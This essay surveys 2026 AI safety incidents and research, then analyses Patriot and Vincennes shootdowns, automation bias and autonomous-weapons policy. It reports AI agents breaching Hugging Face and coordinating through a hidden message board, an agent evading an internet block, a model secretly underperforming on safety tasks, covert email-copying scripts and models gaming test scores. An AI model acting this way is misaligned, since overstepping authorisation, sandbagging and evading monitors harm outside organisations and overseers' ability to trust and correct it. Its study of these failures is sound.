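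AI companies investigate safety incidents better than they did a few years ago. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September 2026 and introduced an internal process for reporting problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had reached the live systems of outside organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* dates the earliest to April, which suggests that incident went unnoticed for months. Companies still do much of this work on their own models, whereas a government agency normally investigates an airliner crash.

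Sharing what they learn is also a recent habit. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call for common reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. They were two of the lead writers of this research agenda, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. It gives priority to three problems:

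- the growth of misuse, especially in cyberattacks and sexual abuse material;
- open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify;
- tests and controls that still work when a model can tell that people are testing it.

The comparison with aviation is weakest for open-weight models. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX around the world, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, and users can remove its safeguards. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. That gives researchers little time to find a fault in a closed model before people can download an open one with similar abilities.

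They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. So the inductive argument leaves out a necessary premise, that somebody must apply the fixes. An airline that ignores a mandatory repair is not allowed to fly the aircraft, but Casper and Mindermann think AI developers need stronger incentives and more accountability to adopt the best practices. Better research alone may therefore not reduce the risk much.

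### AI that does the safety research

The strongest evidence for the argument in 2026 is probably an experiment in which AI did the research. In the Anthropic study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known failures of language models. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving way to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer.

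Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the existing research and each other's results, proposed a training method, and tried it for about half an hour on a small model with roughly two to seven billion adjustable numbers. A separate program then scored the retrained model on three to five safety tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

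closed share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model resisted 40% of jailbreaks before training and 70% afterwards, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across all tests, which is zero if even one test shows no progress. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

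The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and methods chosen for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the retrained models did better in almost every comparison. On the seven failures for which human researchers had offered ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one.

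That last result is less impressive than it sounds, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a direct comparison. Cost may matter more, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

Research can also reduce a failure without removing it. In comparisons on sycophancy, the full team of agents closed between 23% and 29% of the gap, so most of the problem remained. The runs offer some support for sharing data, because the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1% when the agents could no longer read each other's findings, though each figure comes from a single run.

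In a smaller experiment that came closer to a commercial product, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training examples for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a behavioural audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This is a reason to hope that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe.

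The study provides almost no evidence that fixes last, because Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. It also assumes that somebody has already found the failure and built a test for it. Some of the agents also broke the rules. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8, and it may have missed the tricks it was worst at recognising.

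### Why trial and error may not be enough

Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, doubt that automated research can move from studying known failures to judging whether a whole system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, accept that trial and error usually corrects scientific mistakes. For decades, physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments showed otherwise. That mistake put no lives at risk, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a very powerful AI is safe and release it, they may not get another attempt.

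Bowkis and colleagues' other main worry is about combining evidence from different tests. Suppose that five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as 10%. Agents that are copies of the same model will tend to share blind spots. Training also rewards them for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers overlook. The researchers expect this even from AI that is not trying to deceive anyone.

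An AI system might hide its abilities during tests, which seems a serious objection to the premise that researchers can find its failures. OpenAI conceded that its staff would probably not catch GPT-6 Astra if it deliberately did this, according to the AI news site Transformer.

### What the developers' ratings are worth

In its *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic estimates a "low" risk that one of its models will cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody intended. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model got the best results of any so far on Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour, and that it is much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits users set. Outside evaluators also tested the model before release.

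This looks like the steady progress the argument predicts only when taken alone, because the rating had recently got worse. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of the company's most capable generally available model as "very low". By 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had changed this to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The models may have been no more dangerous in September than in July, but the company had been too confident in its July rating and learned this from accidents.

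Progress was also uneven within a single model. Without the finished product's extra safeguards, Claude Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

### The failures of 2026

In the best-known accident, between 11 and 13 July, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to The Next Web, hundreds of agents coordinated through a hidden message board. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that, according to OpenAI, the agents were trying to solve the test and nobody intended the attack. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside the company only on 19 July.

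OpenAI then built a new test based on the incident, which is roughly what an aviation investigator would want. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. Without its production safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never did. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate could still be above zero, but the improvement is large.

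It did not carry over to every test. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers. This finding deserves extra weight because it came from outside the company. OpenAI had designed its own test around one known accident, and AISI tested a somewhat different scenario.

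At the end of September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The original press report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. They may not have included the test built after the Hugging Face breach, so the results do not show that the earlier fix had stopped working.

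Jain gave a reason such fixes might wear off. OpenAI had made the model less inclined to give up on hard tasks, and a more persistent model is also more likely to carry on when it should stop and ask. Training a learned system for one purpose can change behaviour that seems unrelated, whereas an airline can replace a cracked bolt without affecting the radio. Safety training may itself sometimes cause the problem. In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. The company suspected, but was not sure, that the cause was training meant to help models resist hidden malicious instructions. If so, a safety measure created a new risk, as with the cockpit door.

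In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo tried to train models not to break rules covertly. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, they found that they could "significantly reduce, but not eliminate these behaviors", partly because the models could tell when they were being tested.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around a block on internet access during training. Mint reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, although staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The company had taken about a week to notice the July incident. The incidents were very different in scale, so this is only weak evidence that detection is getting faster.

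In an outside comparison from late 2026, the security company Gray Swan measured how often different developers' models cheat to get a higher score without doing the task. The rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, over 25 test scenarios, through 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's Bulgarian news report *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати*. The lowest rate shows that developers can make this failure rare, but the highest suggests that some developers lack the methods for doing so or have not used them.

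### Researchers who disagree about where this leads

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that alignment is not solved but increasingly looks solvable. Chen and colleagues are more narrowly optimistic, concluding that automating research on failures people already understand well "may be practical in the near term".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who directs a centre for AI safety at Berkeley, is much more doubtful. At a conference in November he asked, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" He considers the Hugging Face breach a significant loss of control and thinks something similar could easily happen in financial markets. In a separate case, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did less of the work on tasks framed as safety research, often without saying so. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research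 Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, said such a surprise shows "you have no idea what's going on in there", as quoted in the blogger Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. An OpenAI researcher offered a milder explanation, that the model found the tasks dubious but didn't want to refuse openly.

Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI question whether their most advanced unreleased models can be released safely. The sources were anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than a signed statement.

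The two sides can accept most of the same evidence because they are often discussing different periods. Optimists mostly ask whether people can make the next model safe enough to help with the one after it, while Russell's question is about "forever". If each handover from one model to the next has a 95% chance of success, any single handover will probably succeed, but the chance that ten in a row succeed is only about 60%.

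### Could safety measures make the first disaster worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne turn this worry into an argument against safety measures themselves. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her means she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

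Applied to AI, the argument has four premises. A serious safety failure, defined as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety measures delay that first failure until AI is more powerful. People should not do what they expect to make things worse. If all four premises are true, people should not make AI safer.

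Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers to say which premise is false. They do not apply it to aircraft maintenance checklists, because these do not obviously make later accidents worse. They grant that checklists may have led to bigger aircraft and so to deadlier crashes, but they think mass air travel is well worth that risk. They would worry more if engineers were moving towards vehicles that carried millions of people at once.

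The argument relies heavily on the assumption that failure is certain. Let *q*₀ be the probability of a serious failure without the safety measure and *D*₀ the number of deaths it would cause, and let *q*₁ and *D*₁ be the same quantities with the measure. The measure increases expected deaths only if *q*₁*D*₁ > *q*₀*D*₀. When failure is certain either way, both probabilities are 1 and only the size of the disaster matters. Suppose an early failure would certainly kill 10,000 people and a later one would kill a million. If the measure merely delays the failure, it causes 990,000 more deaths. If it also reduces the chance of any serious failure to 0.5%, expected deaths fall to 5,000 and the measure is worth having. At 10%, expected deaths are 100,000, so the measure still does harm. The argument can therefore hold without certainty, but only if later disasters would be much worse and the measure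 does too little to prevent them.

Whether failure is certain depends on how the risk changes over time. If *pₙ* is the probability of a serious failure in year *n*, given that none has happened before, the chance of never having one is the product of all the terms (1 − *pₙ*). With a constant risk of 1% a year, that product shrinks towards zero, and a failure is 63% likely within a century. But if the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 18%. The premise that failure is certain therefore assumes that research cannot keep reducing the risk fast enough, and anyone who accepts the inductive argument has a reason to reject that assumption.

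Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safety measure relies on fallible parts, such as the people who write the rules and the switches that cut the power, and that there is a limit to how reliable these parts can get. If the yearly risk can never fall below some fixed level, a failure is certain eventually, but it may be a long way off. With a minimum risk of one in a million per year, it would take about 700,000 years for the chance of a failure to reach one half. They also argue that perfect safety needs fine control while destruction does not, which is plausible but doesn't establish what the minimum risk is.

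They are less certain when answering a different objection in the paper. There they call it implausible to be completely sure that AI will destroy humanity, since a superintelligent machine might simply ignore people. The two positions are consistent, because 10,000 deaths are far short of extinction, but the second shows how hard it is to be certain about the behaviour of machines that nobody has built.

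Whether safety measures lead to a more powerful failure depends on the measure. Better training that lets a company sell a stronger model resembles the chalk. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more like telling the climber to wait, though only briefly, since GPT-6.2 Astra was out by mid-November. People can also learn from small failures before a large one happens. The Hugging Face breach led to new tests and an outside investigation, and there is no report that it killed anyone. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. That assumes climbers learn too little from each fall to change the odds, but people in aviation learned a great deal from accidents.

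They do not object to ordinary measures that limit the damage, such as an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI has released, unless these measures encourage companies to build stronger AI sooner. This fits a 2026 change in the Singapore research agenda, which made society's resilience to AI failures a separate research area because prevention had proved insufficient.

The argument is weaker for a homing drone with a fixed program, because the drone does not become more powerful while engineers improve its target recognition. It would apply if an army responded to better recognition by giving the drone a larger warhead or letting it search a whole city.

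## How supervised weapons have killed the wrong people

Weapon crews have killed allies and civilians despite an obvious precaution against faulty weapons, which is to have a person approve each attack or at least be able to stop it. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft. In 1988 a US Navy cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner. Investigators found several causes for each shootdown, as a well-known theory of accidents predicts.

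### System accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the theory of system accidents, which he also called "normal accidents", after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In a system accident, parts interact in a way that nobody expected, even though some of them may be working as designed. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one failure quickly leads to the next. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a timetabling error can wait a few days. An assembly line is tightly coupled but simple, so a stoppage spreads quickly but everyone can see where it began.

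Three Mile Island had both properties. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it was closed. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one.

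Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding safeguards. But each safeguard is another part that can break or confuse people and cause an accident of its own, as the reinforced cockpit door did. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Other researchers were more impressed by how rarely some dangerous organisations have accidents. On an aircraft carrier, jets land and take off a few metres from fuel and bombs, and much of the crew is young and soon moves on. Researchers from Berkeley who went to sea with these crews in the 1980s called the carriers high-reliability organisations. They found that even the most junior sailor could halt flight operations and that crews constantly looked for small signs of trouble. When a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported losing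 a tool on the deck, where an engine could have sucked it in, the ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until someone found the tool. The sailor received a commendation the next day.

Either theory can explain almost any safety record after the fact. Perrow's supporters can dismiss a decade without accidents as too short, and their opponents can say that an organisation that had an accident was never highly reliable. A fair test would classify the systems and organisations in advance, then count accidents and near misses for many years among groups that use similar equipment. Good habits should make accidents from unexpected combinations of failures rarer if the carrier researchers are right, but should leave their rate per operation unchanged if such habits prevent only simple failures.

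The political scientist Scott Sagan came closest to such a test in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), which examined the history of American nuclear weapons. No weapon had exploded by accident, but he found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better. However, he studied only one arsenal and had no comparison group.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot system for more than 35 years, says in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army's Patriot units do not qualify as high-reliability organisations. Practice may partly explain why they differ from aircraft carriers, because a carrier at sea can launch aircraft every day, while a Patriot crew may never see a real enemy missile.

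### The Tornado

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the official inquiry, attributes this partly to very broad criteria, which the descending jet met. The Army had based the criteria on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have.

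The crew saw a symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an automatic identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, as their rules allowed in self-defence, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

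The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had a fault, most likely a power failure that might not have triggered a cockpit warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The procedures for returning aircraft also did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

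US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Its officials attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board accepted that the transponder had failed, but it also listed the Patriot's criteria, firing doctrine and training among the causes. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had little practice in spotting false alarms. The British list seems more useful, because a working transponder would have saved this aircraft, but the next one with a failed transponder would have faced the same danger.

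The board made 12 recommendations, including research into IFF failures and closer coordination between the people who plan flights and those who run operations. The commander who reviewed its work added that every aircraft should test its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that engineers should make the cockpit warning work for every kind of failure.

### The F/A-18

The next loss began with a safeguard that commanders added after the loss of the Tornado. They ordered Patriot launchers into standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look, but according to Hawley, they left the engagement software in automatic mode.

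On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the software was in automatic mode and the order launched a missile. It flew towards the false target, switched on its own seeker, and probably locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The jet's pilot, Nathan White, was killed.

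According to a December 2004 press report in the AI Incident Database, a military investigation attributed the loss to operators at two batteries. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. He had warned about the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, and an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong.

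The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the whole campaign and found that Patriots had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 missions in the same airspace. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. The Patriot's designers had planned for heavy missile attacks, in which nearly every alarm would be real.

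The board wanted the Pentagon to fix the IFF, which exercises had already shown to perform poorly, and to give operators more control. It also wanted air defence systems to share what they detected. CNA (2017), a report from an American organisation that studies military operations, warns that systems that work badly together increase the risk of killing friendly troops, and that autonomous systems could make this worse.

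More control also carries a risk. After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get permission. No more missiles came, so nobody found out how many people would have died because of the new rule.

### The Vincennes and Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. The airliner was flying along a civilian air route when the ship hit it with two missiles, seven minutes after takeoff. According to the study *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, all 290 people on board died.

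The ship had Aegis, an advanced radar and combat system. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes a review by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer, who wrote that Aegis worked as designed and collected accurate data. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, so the crew had to.

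The crew made two important mistakes. An operator picked up a military IFF signal and announced that the airliner was an F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, because the equipment kept listening to the area he had first selected unless he changed the setting by hand. Then, when the airliner was about 15 miles away, a sailor began reporting that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was actually climbing, and was above 13,000 feet when the captain decided to fire, 20 to 30 seconds after the first false report.

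The inquiry could not explain the false reports. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led it, suggested that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. Some later researchers also suspect a software problem. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and after the system merged them, it reused the discarded number for a distant US aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen that aircraft's altitude instead of the airliner's.

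The chairman doubted that either mistake changed the outcome. The captain had less than five minutes, the aircraft was flying towards him from a military airfield during a battle, and nobody on board answered his warnings. Without the F-14 report, the ship's crew would still have labelled it "unidentified assumed hostile". That may be right, but it is as much a criticism of the procedure as an excuse for the captain, because the airliner's crew had only minutes to show that they were civilian and did not know anyone was asking. The chairman recommended better displays, including one showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

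In December 2024 the USS Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. The ship also nearly hit a second F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes "a myriad of issues, some systemic".

### What better software would have fixed

| Failure | Would better software have prevented it? |
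|---|---|
| A descending jet met the Patriot's criteria for a missile | Probably, with narrower criteria, at the risk of missing an unfamiliar missile |
| The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF had failed | Yes, with a warning that covered every fault |
| The battery lacked communications equipment and some IFF codes | No |
| "Ready" meant "fire" | Yes, with a separate command for firing |
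| The Vincennes may have read another aircraft's IFF signal | Yes, if the query had followed the selected aircraft |
| The crew reported that a climbing airliner was descending | Probably, with the direction displayed beside the track |
| The airliner flew over a battle and did not answer warnings | No |

Most of the software fixes are simple and need no AI, but in these cases people mostly noticed the need for them after the deaths. Software would not have fixed the other failures, which came from supply, planning and the decision to fight beneath a busy air route. A more accurate target recogniser would have operated under the same conditions.

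### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. It leads people to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

In an experiment published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flying task that included watching gauges, which were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

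If the same rate applied to a weapon, an operator's veto would stop only about a third of its wrong attacks. Trained crews might do better than students, but the Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the machine. The experiment also gave people reliable gauges to check, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had a radar symbol and an unanswered query, both of which pointed to a missile.

The computer aboard the Vincennes displayed the airliner's correct altitude, but the crew reported the wrong one. Automation bias therefore does not explain the shootdown, and more trust in the computer might have saved the airliner. Advice to trust machines less is too simple, because people also misread accurate data when they expect an attack.

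Over-reliance may also have contributed to the bombing of a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Officials told Bloomberg that an internal Pentagon inquiry had found outdated intelligence and heavy reliance on AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the officials said some staff had expected Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data. In September, The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) noted that the Pentagon had not published the inquiry and the available reporting did not establish that an AI system had chosen the school.

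### When a person can stop a mistake

After the Patriot losses, an Army general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that the less they do themselves, the longer they take to understand a problem. US policy requires human judgment over the use of force, but in his experience officials would consider a similar rule satisfied by "a warm body" at the controls. He concludes that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

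Longer decision times help, but other things matter too. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided missile at a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture from the missile's camera became clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer said he was ditching the missile and steered it into an empty field. He had much less time than the Patriot crew, but he had a direct view of the target and a simple way to abort. He was already flying the missile by hand, so he did not have to work out what a machine was doing.

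Human knowledge that the machine lacks can help in the same way. In September 1983 a Soviet early warning system indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it absurd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. This is the favourite example of people who want humans in charge of weapons, with good reason, but the outcome also depended on luck. If the same fault had shown 500 missiles, Petrov's reasoning would have given him no grounds for doubt.

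Supervision that comes too late to prevent the first mistake can still limit the damage. Scharre points out that Patriot crews could stop firing once they realised something was wrong. The day after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. A fully automatic Patriot might have gone on to shoot down many more friendly aircraft.

Hawley wants crews to learn from hard cases where the machine is wrong, and to stay in the job long enough to become experts. But he does not want a person to approve every shot, because when dozens of missiles arrive at once, operators who check each one may let some through. He favours a high degree of automation for such attacks, which is reasonable if there is little else in the sky.

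### One error in every weapon

Scharre's main argument is about what happens if no one can step in. He compares three weapons that might use the same software to find enemy radars. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar someone has chosen. A Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, searches a wide area for more than two hours but can hit only one target. A reusable drone with several missiles could search for longer and attack repeatedly. If the shared software mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the HARM will probably do the least damage and the drone the most.

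Identical weapons have identical faults, so he also counts the whole fleet. Suppose that *N* weapons share a fault, that each carries *m* munitions and attacks *r* times an hour, and that *t* hours pass before someone stops them. In the worst case, the number of wrong attacks is about

*N* × min(*m*, *rt*)

If 200 drones carry four munitions each and attack once every ten minutes, they could make up to 600 wrong attacks in half an hour without control. Stopping them after ten minutes would limit this to about 200. The formula does not measure how likely the fault is, but it shows why a low probability may not be reassuring.

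Human errors are usually less synchronised than those of drones that share a fault. If 1,000 soldiers each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of attacking the wrong target on a given day, on average one of them will do so, and the chance that more than ten do is about one in 100 million. If 1,000 drones share a fault that appears on one day in 1,000 and makes them all attack the wrong target, the average is also one wrong attack a day, but all 1,000 attacks happen on the same day.

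This contrast slightly overstates how independent human errors are. The Army gave its Patriot crews the same training and the same misplaced trust, so their errors were linked too. But Scharre is right that machines can fail together in far more similar ways. He cites eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, a situation nobody had tested the software for.

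CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* rates the real risk behind the most common fears about such weapons as low. It argues that critics overlook the larger process in which armies use weapons, which has many steps before anyone attacks. That is a fair objection to stories about a lone killer robot, but the Patriot was also part of a larger process, and several of the failures, such as the flight procedures and the missing codes, came from that process.

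### Two systems that react to each other

Two machines can cause a disaster together even if each does what its owner intended. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for the same book about flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round multiplied both prices by about 1.27, so the book was eventually listed at more than $23 million.

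Weapons could escalate in the same way. Suppose one side's system fires *a* shots for every shot it detects, and the other side's fires *b*. Each full round multiplies the shooting by *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 1.2, one accidental shot becomes about 38 after ten rounds, which might take twenty seconds. If both are 0.8, the exchange dies out. Each army can choose its own number, but the enemy will keep the other one secret, so neither army can test the combination before a crisis.

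Scharre's example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main American share index fell nearly 10% within minutes. An official report attributed the crash to an automated sale that interacted with fast trading programs, though other researchers dispute the details. Stock exchanges now halt trading when prices fall too fast. No outside authority can halt a battle this way, so armed forces would have to build limits into their own weapons, such as a maximum number of shots before a person must authorise more. Such a limit would also leave a ship exposed in a real attack.

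*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, presents inadvertent escalation as a possible result of fielding AI before its users understand how it fails. In a crisis, a patrol drone that shot at a legitimate target could start the fighting before any government had decided to, though no known war has started this way.

### Drone boats off California

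Recent accidents with autonomous military craft have been much less serious, but some involved the same kinds of failure. In July 2025 the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a drone boat from another manufacturer hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. A few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it. Rescuers pulled the support boat's captain from the sea.

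Another Navy exercise that May came closer to the fleet-wide failure that Scharre describes. The Wall Street Journal reported that more than a dozen boats running software from the defence company Anduril stopped responding to commands and shut down, leaving them adrift and a danger to other vessels. Stopping is a sensible default when one boat malfunctions, but a dozen boats that stop at once can block a shipping lane. Sailors later warned in a report that someone could have died. Anduril replied that such failures are a normal part of testing, which is fair, since a test is the best place to find them.

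## What governments require of autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense expects its autonomous weapons to fail sometimes. Its main rule on them is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive it first issued in 2012 and last revised publicly in January 2023. Designers must "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The glossary defines minimizing as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels", rather than to the lowest possible level, while the weapon still does its job. The glossary expressly rules out lowering the risk by never attacking anything.

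This is the usual engineering sense of "safe", and any useful weapon needs some version of it. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level and leaves an under secretary to oversee how minimum thresholds are set. It defines an unintended attack as one on people or things that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The definition includes collateral damage only when it exceeds what the law and their orders allow, so civilian deaths within those limits do not count as failures.

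### Testing against an enemy who adapts

Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

The directive treats jamming, decoys, false signals and hacking as causes of failure, alongside coding errors and human mistakes. Designers must protect the weapon against tampering, and testers must attack its software repeatedly. This approach is sound because a weapon used in war has to work even when someone interferes with it. But the directive does not define "sufficient confidence" numerically, so it does not specify how low an error rate the tests must demonstrate.

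Before fielding a weapon, the department must also show that it can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Every change then needs new testing to check that it has not damaged critical safety features. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) describes how these requirements conflict. Armed forces want to retrain their software on recent battlefield data, but testing one version can take longer than developing the next, and even a small change in the training data can alter a model's behaviour.

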